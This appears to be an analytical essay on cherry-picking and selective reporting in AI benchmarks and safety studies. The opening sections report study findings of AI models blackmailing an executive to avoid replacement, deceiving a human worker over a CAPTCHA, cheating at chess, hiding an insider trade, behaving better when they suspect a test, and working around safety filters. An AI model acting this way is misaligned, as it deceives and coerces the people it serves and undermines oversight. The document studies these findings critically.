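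Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* later gave a fuller account, with results for 16 models. Each model played an AI that monitored a fictional company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned that an executive, Kyle, was having an affair and would replace it that day with a system that had different goals. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

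Those rates are for a scenario that Anthropic designed to produce blackmail. Its researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off alternatives to blackmail by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board could not be reached. Anthropic explained all this and wrote that it knew of no such case in real use. It also pointed out that a similar search on other companies' models might have found scenarios in which those models did worse than Claude.

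Small changes to the scenario had large effects. When the replacement had the same goals as the original, Opus 4 still used blackmail 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1 never did. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96% to 37%. With no threat and no conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. The 96% is therefore a good estimate only for the prompt that produced it, and can't be used to estimate how often an AI assistant would blackmail its employer.

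Anthropic also selected which results to show first. The opening chart in its report shows five models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more. The full chart, further down, includes four models at 15% or less, one of which, Llama 4 Maverick, never used blackmail with that prompt. The opening chart's caption directs readers to the full one, but a journalist in a hurry would have thought that every major model used blackmail most of the time.

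The artificial setting could also have made the rate too low. In another version, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer in the laboratory than it is. But Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

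### Chimps and existence proofs

The best-known criticism of this kind of research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but her researchers had not worked out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

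OpenAI's GPT-4 system card describes an episode in which the model pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and operated the browser. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much encouragement the model got.

Rates can also mislead if the definition of misbehaviour is too broad. In one chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the researchers who ran the study also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when they may just have been bad moves.

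Their complaint about anecdotes only partly applies to the blackmail study, because Anthropic reported rates, ran a control condition and released its code. Their objection to the scenario itself is stronger. The scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure, so they argue that it provides little evidence of how inclined models are to blackmail people in less contrived situations. Anthropic's own variations support this objection, since changing one condition reduced GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 80% to zero.

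Researchers who build such scenarios can reply that they only meant to show what is possible. Scheurer and colleagues, whose model made an insider trade and then hid it from its manager, described their result as "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. Chouldechova and colleagues, who strongly criticise attack success rates, accept this as a legitimate use of red-teaming. A company deciding whether to let an AI send emails without approval has good reason to want to know beforehand that blackmail is possible.

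Summerfield and colleagues answer that even an existence proof has to be repeatable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of wrong calls can show which. This is a fair objection to the CAPTCHA story, but not to a result that Anthropic got 96 times in 100. They also reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. They are right about the evidence, but a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions without being exaggerated.

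The blackmail study supports the claim that these models could blackmail someone, but not any claim about how often they would, so both sides can be right about it. People go wrong when they cite it as evidence of frequency. Anthropic's statement that models "consistently chose harm over failure" makes this mistake easier, because it sounds general but is true only of some models in scenarios built to leave them few other options.

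### Trials, searches and transcripts

To weigh an alarming example, a reader needs to know how many times the testers ran the scenario. Anthropic ran its scenario 100 times per model, enough to rule out the 96% blackmail rate being a fluke. In the control condition, a model that never used blackmail in 100 runs could still do so up to about 3% of the time.

Testers should also report how they found the scenario and how many others they tried. If a team reached a 96% rate on its third draft, the weakness it found is probably common, and much more common than one that took another team 3,000 drafts to find. But if both teams published only the final version, their results would look the same.

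Readers also need to know how typical a published transcript is. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife instead of threatening him, and disguised the message as an automated alert. A reader who saw only this memorable transcript could not tell whether the model did this once or in every tenth run. Summerfield and colleagues recommend publishing such examples with their frequency and the circumstances that produced them.

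Developers can estimate some frequencies from ordinary use. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI took anonymised conversations that were broadly representative of recent use and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 replies. OpenAI also warned that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent normal use.

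Anthropic gave a similar figure for Mythos 5.1 after monitoring its use inside the company. The monitoring found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses, though it may have missed some cases. Sometimes the model did this by overstating what the user had authorised. At that rate, a million responses could still include up to 99 such incidents, enough to fill a report with alarming transcripts.

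## When does a selection count as cherry-picking?

Anthropic tested 16 models for its blackmail report but opened the report with a chart of only five, all with high blackmail rates. It told readers where to find the results for the rest. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether the chart was cherry-picked, because they may mean different things by the word.

People define cherry-picking in at least three ways, which this report calls the knowledge, deception and evidence accounts. Under the knowledge account, someone cherry-picks if they have seen the unfavourable results and leave them out. The deception account adds that they must also intend to mislead. Under the evidence account, a selection is cherry-picking if the published results support a different conclusion from the full set, whatever anyone knew.

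### Definitions that waver

Standard definitions of cherry-picking are often inconsistent about whether it requires intent. Bradley Dowden's Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on fallacies treats cherry-picking as another name for the fallacy of suppressed evidence, which it defines as "intentionally failing to use information suspected of being relevant and significant". In Dowden's example, someone defends buying a computer for the company without mentioning that the seller was his brother-in-law, that the computer cost 30% more than elsewhere, or that an unbiased comparison of ten computers put it near the bottom. But Dowden adds that the fallacy "also is said to occur" when someone overlooks the information by accident, although the name is misleading in that case.

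The wavering is understandable. Dowden is cataloguing errors of reasoning, and the argument for the computer is equally weak whether the speaker hid the comparison or didn't know about it. But people only suppress things on purpose, so the name describes what the speaker did as well as what is wrong with the argument.

A lawyer's essay, Schachtman Law's *The Fallacy of Cherry Picking As Seen in American Courtrooms*, has a similar tension. It describes cherry-picking as choosing studies or data to get a desired result, which sounds deliberate, but it also says that cherry-picking needn't involve guilty knowledge. It calls cherry-picking in science "a strict liability offense", meaning that a scientist is at fault even without knowing it.

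Meng is more consistent. In his slides, he uses "selection bias" for both intentional and unintentional selection, and describes cherry-picking as selection that aims to push a proportion towards 0 or 1. He then lists seven kinds of selection that can do damage "even if we don't intend to cherry pick", such as deleting outliers or using only complete records.

### A score that ignores motive

The evidence account is the easiest to turn into a calculation. *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that checks claims about trends, such as whether temperatures rose between two dates. The user specifies all the start and end points that someone could have chosen, and the program calculates the share of those pairs for which the claim holds, called the claim's support. The claim that summers in Detroit are colder than winters has a support of 0.001, because it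 holds for a few pairs of cold summer hours and warm winter hours but almost no others. The paper's introduction mentions people who choose data "with a particular agenda in mind", but an agenda has no effect on the support.

The same calculation works for benchmarks. Suppose Larch beat its equally good rival, Rowan, on ten of the 20 benchmarks and lost on the other ten. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight benchmarks from 20, and 45 of them contain only wins. The claim that Larch wins on all eight therefore has a support of about 0.0004.

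The claim would have the same support if Larch's developer had chosen the eight benchmarks at random and been extraordinarily lucky. Most people wouldn't accuse that developer of cherry-picking, but its customers would get the same false impression.

The score also depends on which alternatives the user counts. If eight of the 20 benchmarks test coding and Larch won all eight, then every coding benchmark supports the claim that Larch is better at coding, but the same wins would badly mislead someone who wanted a general-purpose model. The evidence account doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, but it does require someone to decide what counts as the full evidence.

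### Five developers, one table

To see where the accounts differ, suppose five companies publish identical tables, each showing a model that beats its rivals on eight benchmarks. Each model would do badly on four harder benchmarks that the table leaves out. One person at each company chose what to include:

- Anna wants customers to believe that the model is ahead of its rivals, and knows that it isn't.
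- Bruno knows that the four bad scores would make the model look weaker, but thinks leaving them out is harmless because few customers need the model for such hard tasks.
- Carla had all 12 scores in front of her and took the eight that looked impressive. She didn't care whether they gave a fair picture.
- David heard from an engineer that the model would probably fail the four harder tests, so he cancelled them.
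- Elif saw the four bad scores, looked into the tests and sincerely concluded that they were faulty.

| Person | Knowledge account | Deception account | Evidence account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | Yes, if seeing the scores is enough | No | Yes |
| David | No | Only if he cancelled the tests to keep customers misinformed | Only if tests that nobody ran count as evidence |
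| Elif | Yes, if seeing the scores is enough | No | Only if the tests were sound |

The accounts agree only about Anna's case. Bruno's case shows the main weakness of the deception account. He knew how the missing scores would change how the results looked, and he decided for his customers that they didn't need to see them. Almost any developer that leaves out a bad result can offer Bruno's explanation, and many probably believe it.

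### Misleading people with true statements

What Anna did is called "paltering." Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, use the term for deliberately misleading people without saying anything literally false, and they include selective reporting in it. On their analysis, a full lie involves an intent to deceive, a false statement, and a listener who ends up with a false belief. A successful palter lacks only the false statement.

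One of their examples resembles selective reporting in a benchmark table. Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, might answer a question about his successes by mentioning that he and his partner reached the finals of a recent world championship. He would be leaving out that a sizeable share of the pairs reach the finals, and that his results are more often worse.

Schauer and Zeckhauser's definition of paltering excludes people who mislead others through negligence or even recklessness, so Bruno and Carla are not palterers. But when they discuss penalties, they propose separate treatment for "the negligent or innocent palters", which their own definition rules out. Like Dowden, they extend the word for a deliberate act to an accidental one.

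They also exclude cases where nobody ends up with a false belief. For instance, readers of a CV know that a list of "representative" publications isn't representative, and discount it. If all customers expected a launch table to show only wins, Anna would have tried to palter and failed.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that deliberately misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them, which suggests that Anna behaved no better than a liar. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that paltering does more harm overall than lying because it is harder to detect and punish, and therefore more common.

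In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) tested how willing people are to palter, which means to mislead with true statements. They asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. Half of the participants could tell the truth or lie and say it never had. The other half could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car drives smoothly and had started with no trouble the week before at −5 °F. A sale earned the participant a dollar. The truth gave a 30% chance of a sale, the palter 60% and the lie 80%.

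Although the lie paid better, only 55% of participants who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter. Participants also rated the palter as much more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale against 2.12 for the lie. No participant chose between lying and paltering, and the car was imaginary, so the exact percentages don't apply to companies. But the experiment suggests that people who wouldn't invent a score might still omit one.

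In a separate survey of 184 executives, 52% reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% reported lying outright. About a third thought they were being honest when they paltered. This survey deserves less weight than the experiment. One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations, which she denies, that she fabricated data in other papers. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors reported that she had helped collect data for the survey but not for the experiments. The fourth didn't know.

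Rogers and colleagues also found that people who palter, or mislead with true statements, tend to focus on having told the truth, while the people they deceive focus on having been misled. Arguments about benchmarks often follow this pattern. A developer may insist that every number is correct while a critic insists that the table is misleading, and both can be sincere and right.

People judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question. If a journalist asked Anna about the four harder benchmarks and she replied by listing her eight wins, she would probably lose more trust than she did by publishing the table.

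Even this research is inconsistent about whether paltering requires intent to deceive or only knowledge that others will be misled. Rogers and colleagues write of an "underlying motivation to deceive", but they told participants that palterers state true facts that "knowingly lead their counterparts to false conclusions". Bruno fits only the second description.

### Not caring and not looking

Carla is trying neither to deceive anyone nor to inform them. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" and considers it the essence of bullshit. Liars have to keep track of what they believe is true in order to hide it, but bullshitters don't, and what they produce "need not be false". Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is objectionable only because of how it was made.

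Frankfurt illustrates this with a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who was recovering from having her tonsils out, told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, he objected that she wasn't even trying to be accurate, not that she had lied or made a careless mistake.

Carla could check every score to the last decimal place and still not care whether the eight together give a fair picture. Frankfurt's concept of bullshit covers her only if it applies to the overall impression as well as to each number. He does allow that bullshit can be carefully crafted, and thinks advertising and public relations are full of examples.

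His account explains why Carla is at fault even if she gets lucky. Suppose the four harder benchmarks had turned out to be broken, so the eight wins were representative. Under the evidence account, she would not be at fault. But she would have published the same table either way, so her customers would have had no good reason to rely on it.

David's case is harder for the knowledge account. He has never seen a bad score because he skipped the tests where he expected one. If cherry-picking requires having seen the bad results, a developer can avoid the charge by not running tests it expects to do badly on.

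Dowden's short entry on "willed ignorance" concerns people who have made up their minds and don't want to hear the facts. David might be open to the facts in private, but he doesn't want a score that he would have to publish or hide. Dowden's definition of suppressed evidence fits him a little better, because it covers information that someone merely suspects is relevant. But it is about failing to use information, and David has only an engineer's prediction to use.

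The knowledge account can cover David's case by treating a strong suspicion as knowledge when someone could easily have checked but chose not to for fear of the answer, as some legal standards do. A developer could still skip a test because it costs too much. One can distinguish these cases by asking whether David would have run the tests if the engineer had predicted a win. If so, he skipped them because of the expected result, and cost was an excuse. The same question applies to a developer that puts little effort into elicitation on a virology test because it would prefer a low score.

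David's case is also a problem for the evidence account. He published every result he had, but his customers are as mistaken about the model as Anna's are.

### A criterion chosen afterwards

Elif may have improved her table, because customers learn nothing useful from broken tests. But Anna could give the same explanation. Outsiders would find Elif much easier to believe if she had written down what makes a test faulty before seeing any scores, then applied that rule to all 12 benchmarks.

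*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal definition around such a criterion. The paper covers explanations that tell people what would have changed a model's decision about them. A single decision usually has many such explanations, all of them true, so the provider has to choose which to give.

In one example, a lender's model has rejected a woman's loan application. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few facts about the applicant as possible. One true explanation is that the model would have accepted her if she had been a man, which changes one fact. The lender instead tells her that she would have succeeded if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years, which changes two. The lender has gone against its stated preference in order to hide the role of gender.

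The definition starts with the set of all explanations that the provider's models and methods could produce for that person. A criterion, such as the number of facts an explanation changes, scores each one, and a fixed rule breaks ties so that exactly one ranks first. The provider has cherry-picked if the explanation it gives, *e*, does not rank first (rank(*e*) > 1).

The definition does not include motive, so a lender that gave the second-best explanation because of a software bug would also have cherry-picked. The definition also covers both trivial and serious departures from the criterion, without distinguishing between them.

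This definition extends easily to benchmarks. Suppose a developer says its table shows the eight most widely used benchmarks. If the table includes the ninth and leaves out the third, the developer has cherry-picked by its own standard. Anyone with a ranking of benchmarks by use could check this, without seeing the missing score or the company's emails. But most developers don't state a criterion, and the definition can't be applied without one.

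A developer can also choose its criterion after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a second example, a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Of five available explanations, the one that changes the fewest facts is that she would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender could announce a different criterion, the smallest total change after putting all the facts on a common scale. This narrowly favours, by 1.025 to 1.044, the explanation that she would have got the loan if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. Both criteria are standard in the field, so the lender appears to have followed a sensible rule.

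Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", and hold that the lender has still cherry-picked because its true criterion was the first one. But it isn't clear what makes a criterion the true one. If the lender's real priority was to keep gender out of sight, then its choice ranked first under the criterion it was actually using. Hinns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the criterion is sound and that the provider fixed it independently of the outcome. Their definition depends mostly on that assumption, which also makes the provider's knowledge relevant again, because someone who hasn't seen the options can't tailor a criterion to them.

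Larch's developer could do the same thing with criteria such as "benchmarks released this year" or "benchmarks that grade code by running it". Suppose it considers ten reasonable criteria, each of which picks eight of the 20 benchmarks independently of the scores and the other criteria, and announces the one that makes Larch look best. Under the earlier assumptions, two equally good models would then show an average gap of about 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 if the developer could choose any eight benchmarks. The advantage is smaller, but the developer can give a respectable explanation for its choice.

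Software can help people search for a selection that supports their claim. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) describes an analyst who wants to show that people with a master's degree earn more than people with a bachelor's. She looks for a subset of the data where this is true and whose definition seems natural, since readers would distrust an arbitrary one. The researchers want to help people see how easily a dataset can support opposite claims. Their work also shows that a natural-looking criterion is weak evidence that nobody searched for it.

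Checking whether a provider followed its stated criterion can also fail to reveal cherry-picking. In one of Hinns and colleagues' tests, the provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. The first ten explanations were all consistent with the stated criterion, but when the auditor checked 100, eight were worse than an available alternative. In another test, avoiding those facts led to fewer changes on average in 25 of 100 comparisons, because the search method stops at the first explanation that works. An auditor who expected cherry-picked explanations to look worse would have missed these cases.

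### Which selections could be accidental?

Outsiders usually can't tell what a developer intended, but some kinds of selection are hard to make by accident. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists 44 ways to make results look better than they are, and sorts them by whether each could plausibly be unintentional. Leech and colleagues think a researcher could choose easier benchmarks by accident, but they don't think the same of reporting only the benchmarks on which a model wins or withholding negative results.

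Whether someone knew the scores before choosing what to report is a reasonable rule of thumb for identifying cherry-picking. A team might choose an easy benchmark before it has any scores because the benchmark is popular or cheap to run, but it can't deliberately select the benchmarks it won without knowing which they are. When a table contains only wins and there were many losses to choose from, it is reasonable to suspect that someone knew about the losses.

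The kind of practice is evidence about what someone knew, but there are exceptions in both directions. Elif withheld negative results because she thought they were wrong, and an engineer might lose a bad score in a crash and never realise it was sound. Conversely, a developer might choose an easy benchmark because it expects to do well on it, as David would.

The knowledge account comes closest to what people usually mean when they accuse someone of cherry-picking, but it needs some changes. It should cover David, who suspected the truth and avoided finding out, and Carla, who had the scores and didn't care what they showed. It should not cover Elif, who had seen the scores but honestly thought they would mislead people. "Knowing" therefore has to mean more than having seen a result. The person must also have had reason to think it was good evidence and would change what readers concluded.

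The deception account better fits a narrower, more serious accusation than cherry-picking. It explains why Anna deserves more blame than Bruno, but it clears Bruno entirely. The evidence account doesn't distinguish Anna from someone who was unlucky, but that may not matter to a customer deciding which model to buy, who only needs to know whether the missing scores would have changed their mind.

### Whose knowledge counts in a company?

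In the five examples, one person made each decision, but companies rarely work that way. At Larch's developer, the 34% score might go unpublished even though nobody both saw it and left it out. An engineer might know about the score, a product manager might decide that the table has room for eight rows, and a marketing writer might fill those rows from a spreadsheet that doesn't include the score.

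If only the writer's knowledge counts as the company's, the company can protect itself by keeping its writers uninformed, which is David's trick on a larger scale. But if any employee's knowledge counts, almost every omission by a large company becomes a knowing one, even the omission of a score that an intern saw once and forgot.

A fairer rule would count both what the people who approved the table knew and what they would have learned by asking those who ran the tests. We can reasonably expect them to ask whether any omitted results would change the impression the table gives. If they asked and got a wrong answer, they made an honest mistake. If they didn't ask because they were afraid of the answer, they are in the same position as David.

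Anthropic had a model read internal staff discussions and look for important omissions from a system card. A company that does this is more likely to find a missing result, and has less excuse if it then leaves that result out.

People can also know that a selection will favour a model without seeing any of the results. Suppose a manager asks for a script that finds the eight benchmarks on which Larch has its largest leads and puts those results in a table. Nobody looks at the other 12 scores, but the manager knows the selection rule and so knows that every omitted result is less favourable than the ones in the table. That should count as knowing selection.

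Intent is harder to attribute to a company. The engineer may have wanted to meet a deadline, the manager to keep the table short and the writer to make it persuasive, without any of them wanting to mislead customers. Critics often infer intent from the fact that the company profits from a flattering table. Dowden lists a version of this argument as the "vested interest" fallacy, in which someone rejects a claim just because the speaker stands to gain from it. The profit is a good reason to check the table, but the company would also profit from an accurate table if its model really were better.

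## Can a selection distort the picture without intent?

A critic who can't show what a company intended may still be able to show that its table misleads. The argument that motive is irrelevant to this has three steps:

1. How far a published result should change a reader's mind depends on the selection rule, meaning the pattern by which results get published or left out.
2. The same rule can come from a wish to deceive, from honest judgement, or from a process that nobody designed.
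3. So once the rule is fixed, the motive behind it makes no difference to how far the published results mislead.

Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio depend on the rule for selecting scores. A manager who deletes Larch's 12 worst scores to fool customers and a script that drops them to save space produce the same table from the same scores, so every probability in the calculation is the same whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

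The rule also has to cover what the developer would have published if the scores had been different. The American Statistical Association has advised that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, and which ones. Gelman, a statistician who sat on the committee behind that advice, replied that a reader also needs to know which analyses the researchers would have run on different data (Gelman, 2016). Suppose two developers each publish the same eight coding scores. One would have published them whatever they were, and the other would have switched to mathematics if the coding had gone badly. The first developer's table is better evidence, although the two look identical.

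The other qualification is that the conclusion holds only if the testing is fixed as well as the selection, because a selection rule only sorts results that exist. David published every result he had, but he had cancelled the tests he expected his model to fail. Motive can also affect the harness and the effort put into elicitation.

The second step is easy to accept as a bare possibility, though an innocent process would seldom pick exactly the eight most flattering benchmarks, which a deliberate selector can find every time. The practical question is whether honest people can produce selections nearly as misleading as dishonest ones, and they can in several ways.

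### One analysis, chosen after seeing the data

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a researcher who looks at the data, chooses one reasonable analysis and runs only that. With different data, the same researcher would have chosen a different, equally reasonable analysis. Gelman and Loken write the result as *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where *y* is the data, φ stands for the choices about what to exclude, group and compare, and *T* is the test statistic. If the researcher had fixed those choices beforehand, φ would not depend on *y*. Someone who is "fishing" instead runs many tests and reports the best, *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)).

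Choosing which result to test after seeing the data can mislead as much as fishing, even when the choice is honest. Suppose two models, Larch and Rowan, are equally good, and a benchmark has four task categories with independent noise. One evaluator tests all four categories for a significant lead and reports the best. Another sees on a chart that Larch is furthest ahead on debugging, reasons that customers care about debugging, and tests only that category. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, both evaluators have a 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%, chance of reporting a false win, though the second ran only one test and may not realize anything went wrong.

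Gelman and Loken's examples come from psychology. In 2011 Daryl Bem claimed to have found evidence of extrasensory perception. In his first experiment, 100 students guessed where images would appear on a screen, and did significantly better than chance with erotic pictures but not with others. Bem and two colleagues replied to critics that he had predicted this result from earlier research. Gelman and Loken saw no reason to doubt that, but still objected that his theory, that people react to erotic images before seeing them, would also have fitted the opposite result. Students could have done significantly worse with those images because their arousal got in the way.

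Another of Gelman and Loken's examples is closer to benchmarking. Researchers studying men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth found that the effect they were looking for was significant in their American data only after they dropped two survey questions that seemed unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that the decision may have made sense, but it depended on the data. The same is true when an evaluator drops two unreliable benchmarks after seeing the scores.

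Gelman and Loken's criticism in "The Garden of Forking Paths" rests on a guess about what researchers would have done with data they never had. They admit that this might seem unfair, but consider it unavoidable for anyone who uses p-values. They also think forking paths, the analysis choices that would have changed with the data, matter little when real differences are large and measurements are precise. Such choices could easily decide which of two closely matched models appears to lead, but they won't make a weak model look like a strong one.

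### Checking only the disappointing scores

Meng's list of unintended selections includes "triple checking only when the outcome seems undesirable". Suppose four of Larch's 20 benchmarks have bugs in their scoring software. Two of the bugs raise the score by 5 points and two lower it by 5, so the average is still correct. The team investigates only the scores that look too low, and finds and fixes the two bugs that lowered them. Both fixes are correct and the table now contains fewer errors, but the average is half a point too high.

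Repeating disappointing runs can have a larger effect. Suppose the team knows roughly what Larch should score and reruns any benchmark where it scores lower, in case something went wrong. The team then reports the second score, whatever it is. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the team will rerun about half the benchmarks and raise the average by 0.8 points, whether or not it intends to inflate the results.

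Checking unexpectedly low scores is sensible, since they often mean that something has broken. Unexpectedly high scores may mean the same, but people are less likely to check a result that doesn't disappoint them. This is probably the easiest of these mechanisms to fall into at an AI company, where people debug tests every day. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it closely examined only the two monitoring tests with bad results, which fits the pattern, although it published those results too. On tests of dangerous capabilities, the unwelcome score is usually the high one, so the same habit would make a model look safer than it is.

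Elif left out four bad scores because she sincerely concluded that the tests were faulty. She may have been right about all four. But if she never looked for faults in the eight tests her model won, her table could still make the model look better than it is.

### Funding the methods that give welcome results

Selection can also act on researchers rather than results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. These can lead to sudden death, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In the late 1970s researchers disagreed about how to test this. A cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks.

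Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick method. With that money they published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the standard one, even among researchers no company paid. A large trial published in 1989 found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had recommended the method before he worked with the industry, so the money hadn't changed his views.

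Holman and Bruner built a simulation to check that selective funding could distort the evidence without corrupting any researcher. In it, 20 researchers compare no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher tests whichever option they think is better, sees their colleagues' data and updates by Bayes' rule. Their methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. A company funds every researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than 3 percentage points.

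Researchers funded by the company run more trials, so their colleagues see more of their data and newcomers to the field are more likely to learn their methods. The funding never changes what any researcher believes or how they work. Even so, modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it less likely still. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had nobody to favour. When methods varied enough, the community often went wrong even without a company.

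A public funder could make matters worse, because when it supported the most productive researchers, it often picked those the company had already made productive. It helped only if it ignored the work the company had paid for.

The model assumes that the company knows in advance how far each researcher's method favours the drug. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real funder could know this, and that the assumption might be producing the result. In their own simulation, a company can learn which of 100 scientists give it welcome results only by funding them and seeing what they find. It makes half of its choices at random so that it keeps trying different scientists. The company still pulled the scientists away from the truth, and when their methods differed enough, it could lead them to the opposite conclusion.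 Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect.

The researchers in these simulations have no bad motives, but a real company might. Another researcher, Winkle, lost his industry contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects, which looks deliberate. But the simulated company is only a rule for distributing money. A company that preferred the quick method because it was cheaper or seemed better would have funded the same people and produced the same consensus.

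Something similar could happen to AI benchmarks if developers gave money, computing time and publicity to groups whose tests happened to suit their models. Even if every benchmark were sound and every score accurate, the field would gradually come to measure what the largest developers' models do well. This is conjecture, since neither simulation is about AI.

### Passing on real results selectively

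*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a strategy that tobacco companies used from the 1950s, promoting genuine studies that happened to suit them. In the simulation, scientists compare two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than A. Those who favour B test it, share their results with some or all of their colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

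Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of B and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that favour A. Nobody invents data, and the scientists hide nothing from the people they report to.

In many versions of the simulation, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist did best when B was only slightly better than A, when each study was small, and when there were many scientists but each policymaker listened to few of them.

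The propagandist needs genuine results that point the wrong way, and small studies produce them more often. If B succeeds 55% of the time, it will succeed in fewer than half the trials in about 26% of studies with ten trials, 13% of studies with 100, and under 0.1% of studies with 1,000. Similarly, someone who wants to misrepresent a model will find more misleading results in a hundred small, noisy evaluations than in a few large ones.

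The result depends on the policymakers being naive. They treat what the propagandist sends them as a fair sample, and they count a study twice if they hear about it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist lost some influence but the overall pattern was similar. The researchers suggest that policymakers might protect themselves by allowing for the filtering when they update their beliefs, but did not simulate this.

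In another version of the model, a well-meaning journalist replaces the propagandist and becomes the policymakers' only source. The journalist tries to be fair by reporting one randomly chosen result in favour of each action in every round. The policymakers still move towards the truth whenever the scientists do, but much more slowly than if the journalist reported everything. In many cases, the policymakers would do better with two results picked at random.

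The journalist did less harm than the propagandist could, but the two follow different rules, so the comparison doesn't show whether motive made a difference. In the simulation, the propagandist's goal amounts to an instruction to pass on every result that favours A. Someone who sincerely believed that all the other studies were flawed would follow the same instruction, and the policymakers would end up with the same false beliefs.

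### Does bias require a motive?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about bias. Wilholt's *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009) starts from the difficulty of saying what is wrong with research that suits its funder. One of its cases is bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that is harmful because it resembles oestrogen. Industry studies kept finding it safe, but they used a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen. The companies could have said that every method has to balance false alarms against missed dangers, and that theirs gave more weight to avoiding false alarms.

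Wilholt's answer, as Ohnesorge (2020) explains in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, is that scientists need shared conventions about method to rely on one another's results, and research is biased when someone breaks such a convention "in order to increase the likelihood of arriving at a preferred result". The words "in order to" suggest a purpose, so Wilholt's account may require a motive. But the rat studies would have been just as uninformative if a laboratory had ordered the wrong rats by mistake.

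Ohnesorge objects that a convention can itself be flawed in a way that suits industry, so research can be biased even when everyone follows the rules. Wilholt's account is also hard to apply to AI, because developers have few conventions to break. They share no standard list of benchmarks, so a developer that leaves one out breaks no convention.

Thomas Kelly defines objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, such as the norm of believing what the evidence supports. This definition doesn't require a motive. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) gives an example that fits it well. Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics, and all three reject her. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thinking. The second sincerely believes in equality but feels that Mary is somehow unsuitable, for reasons that wouldn't survive scrutiny.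 The third is a computer program trained on the records of past students. All three decisions are biased against her, even though only the first evaluator would admit to a low opinion of women and the program has no opinions.

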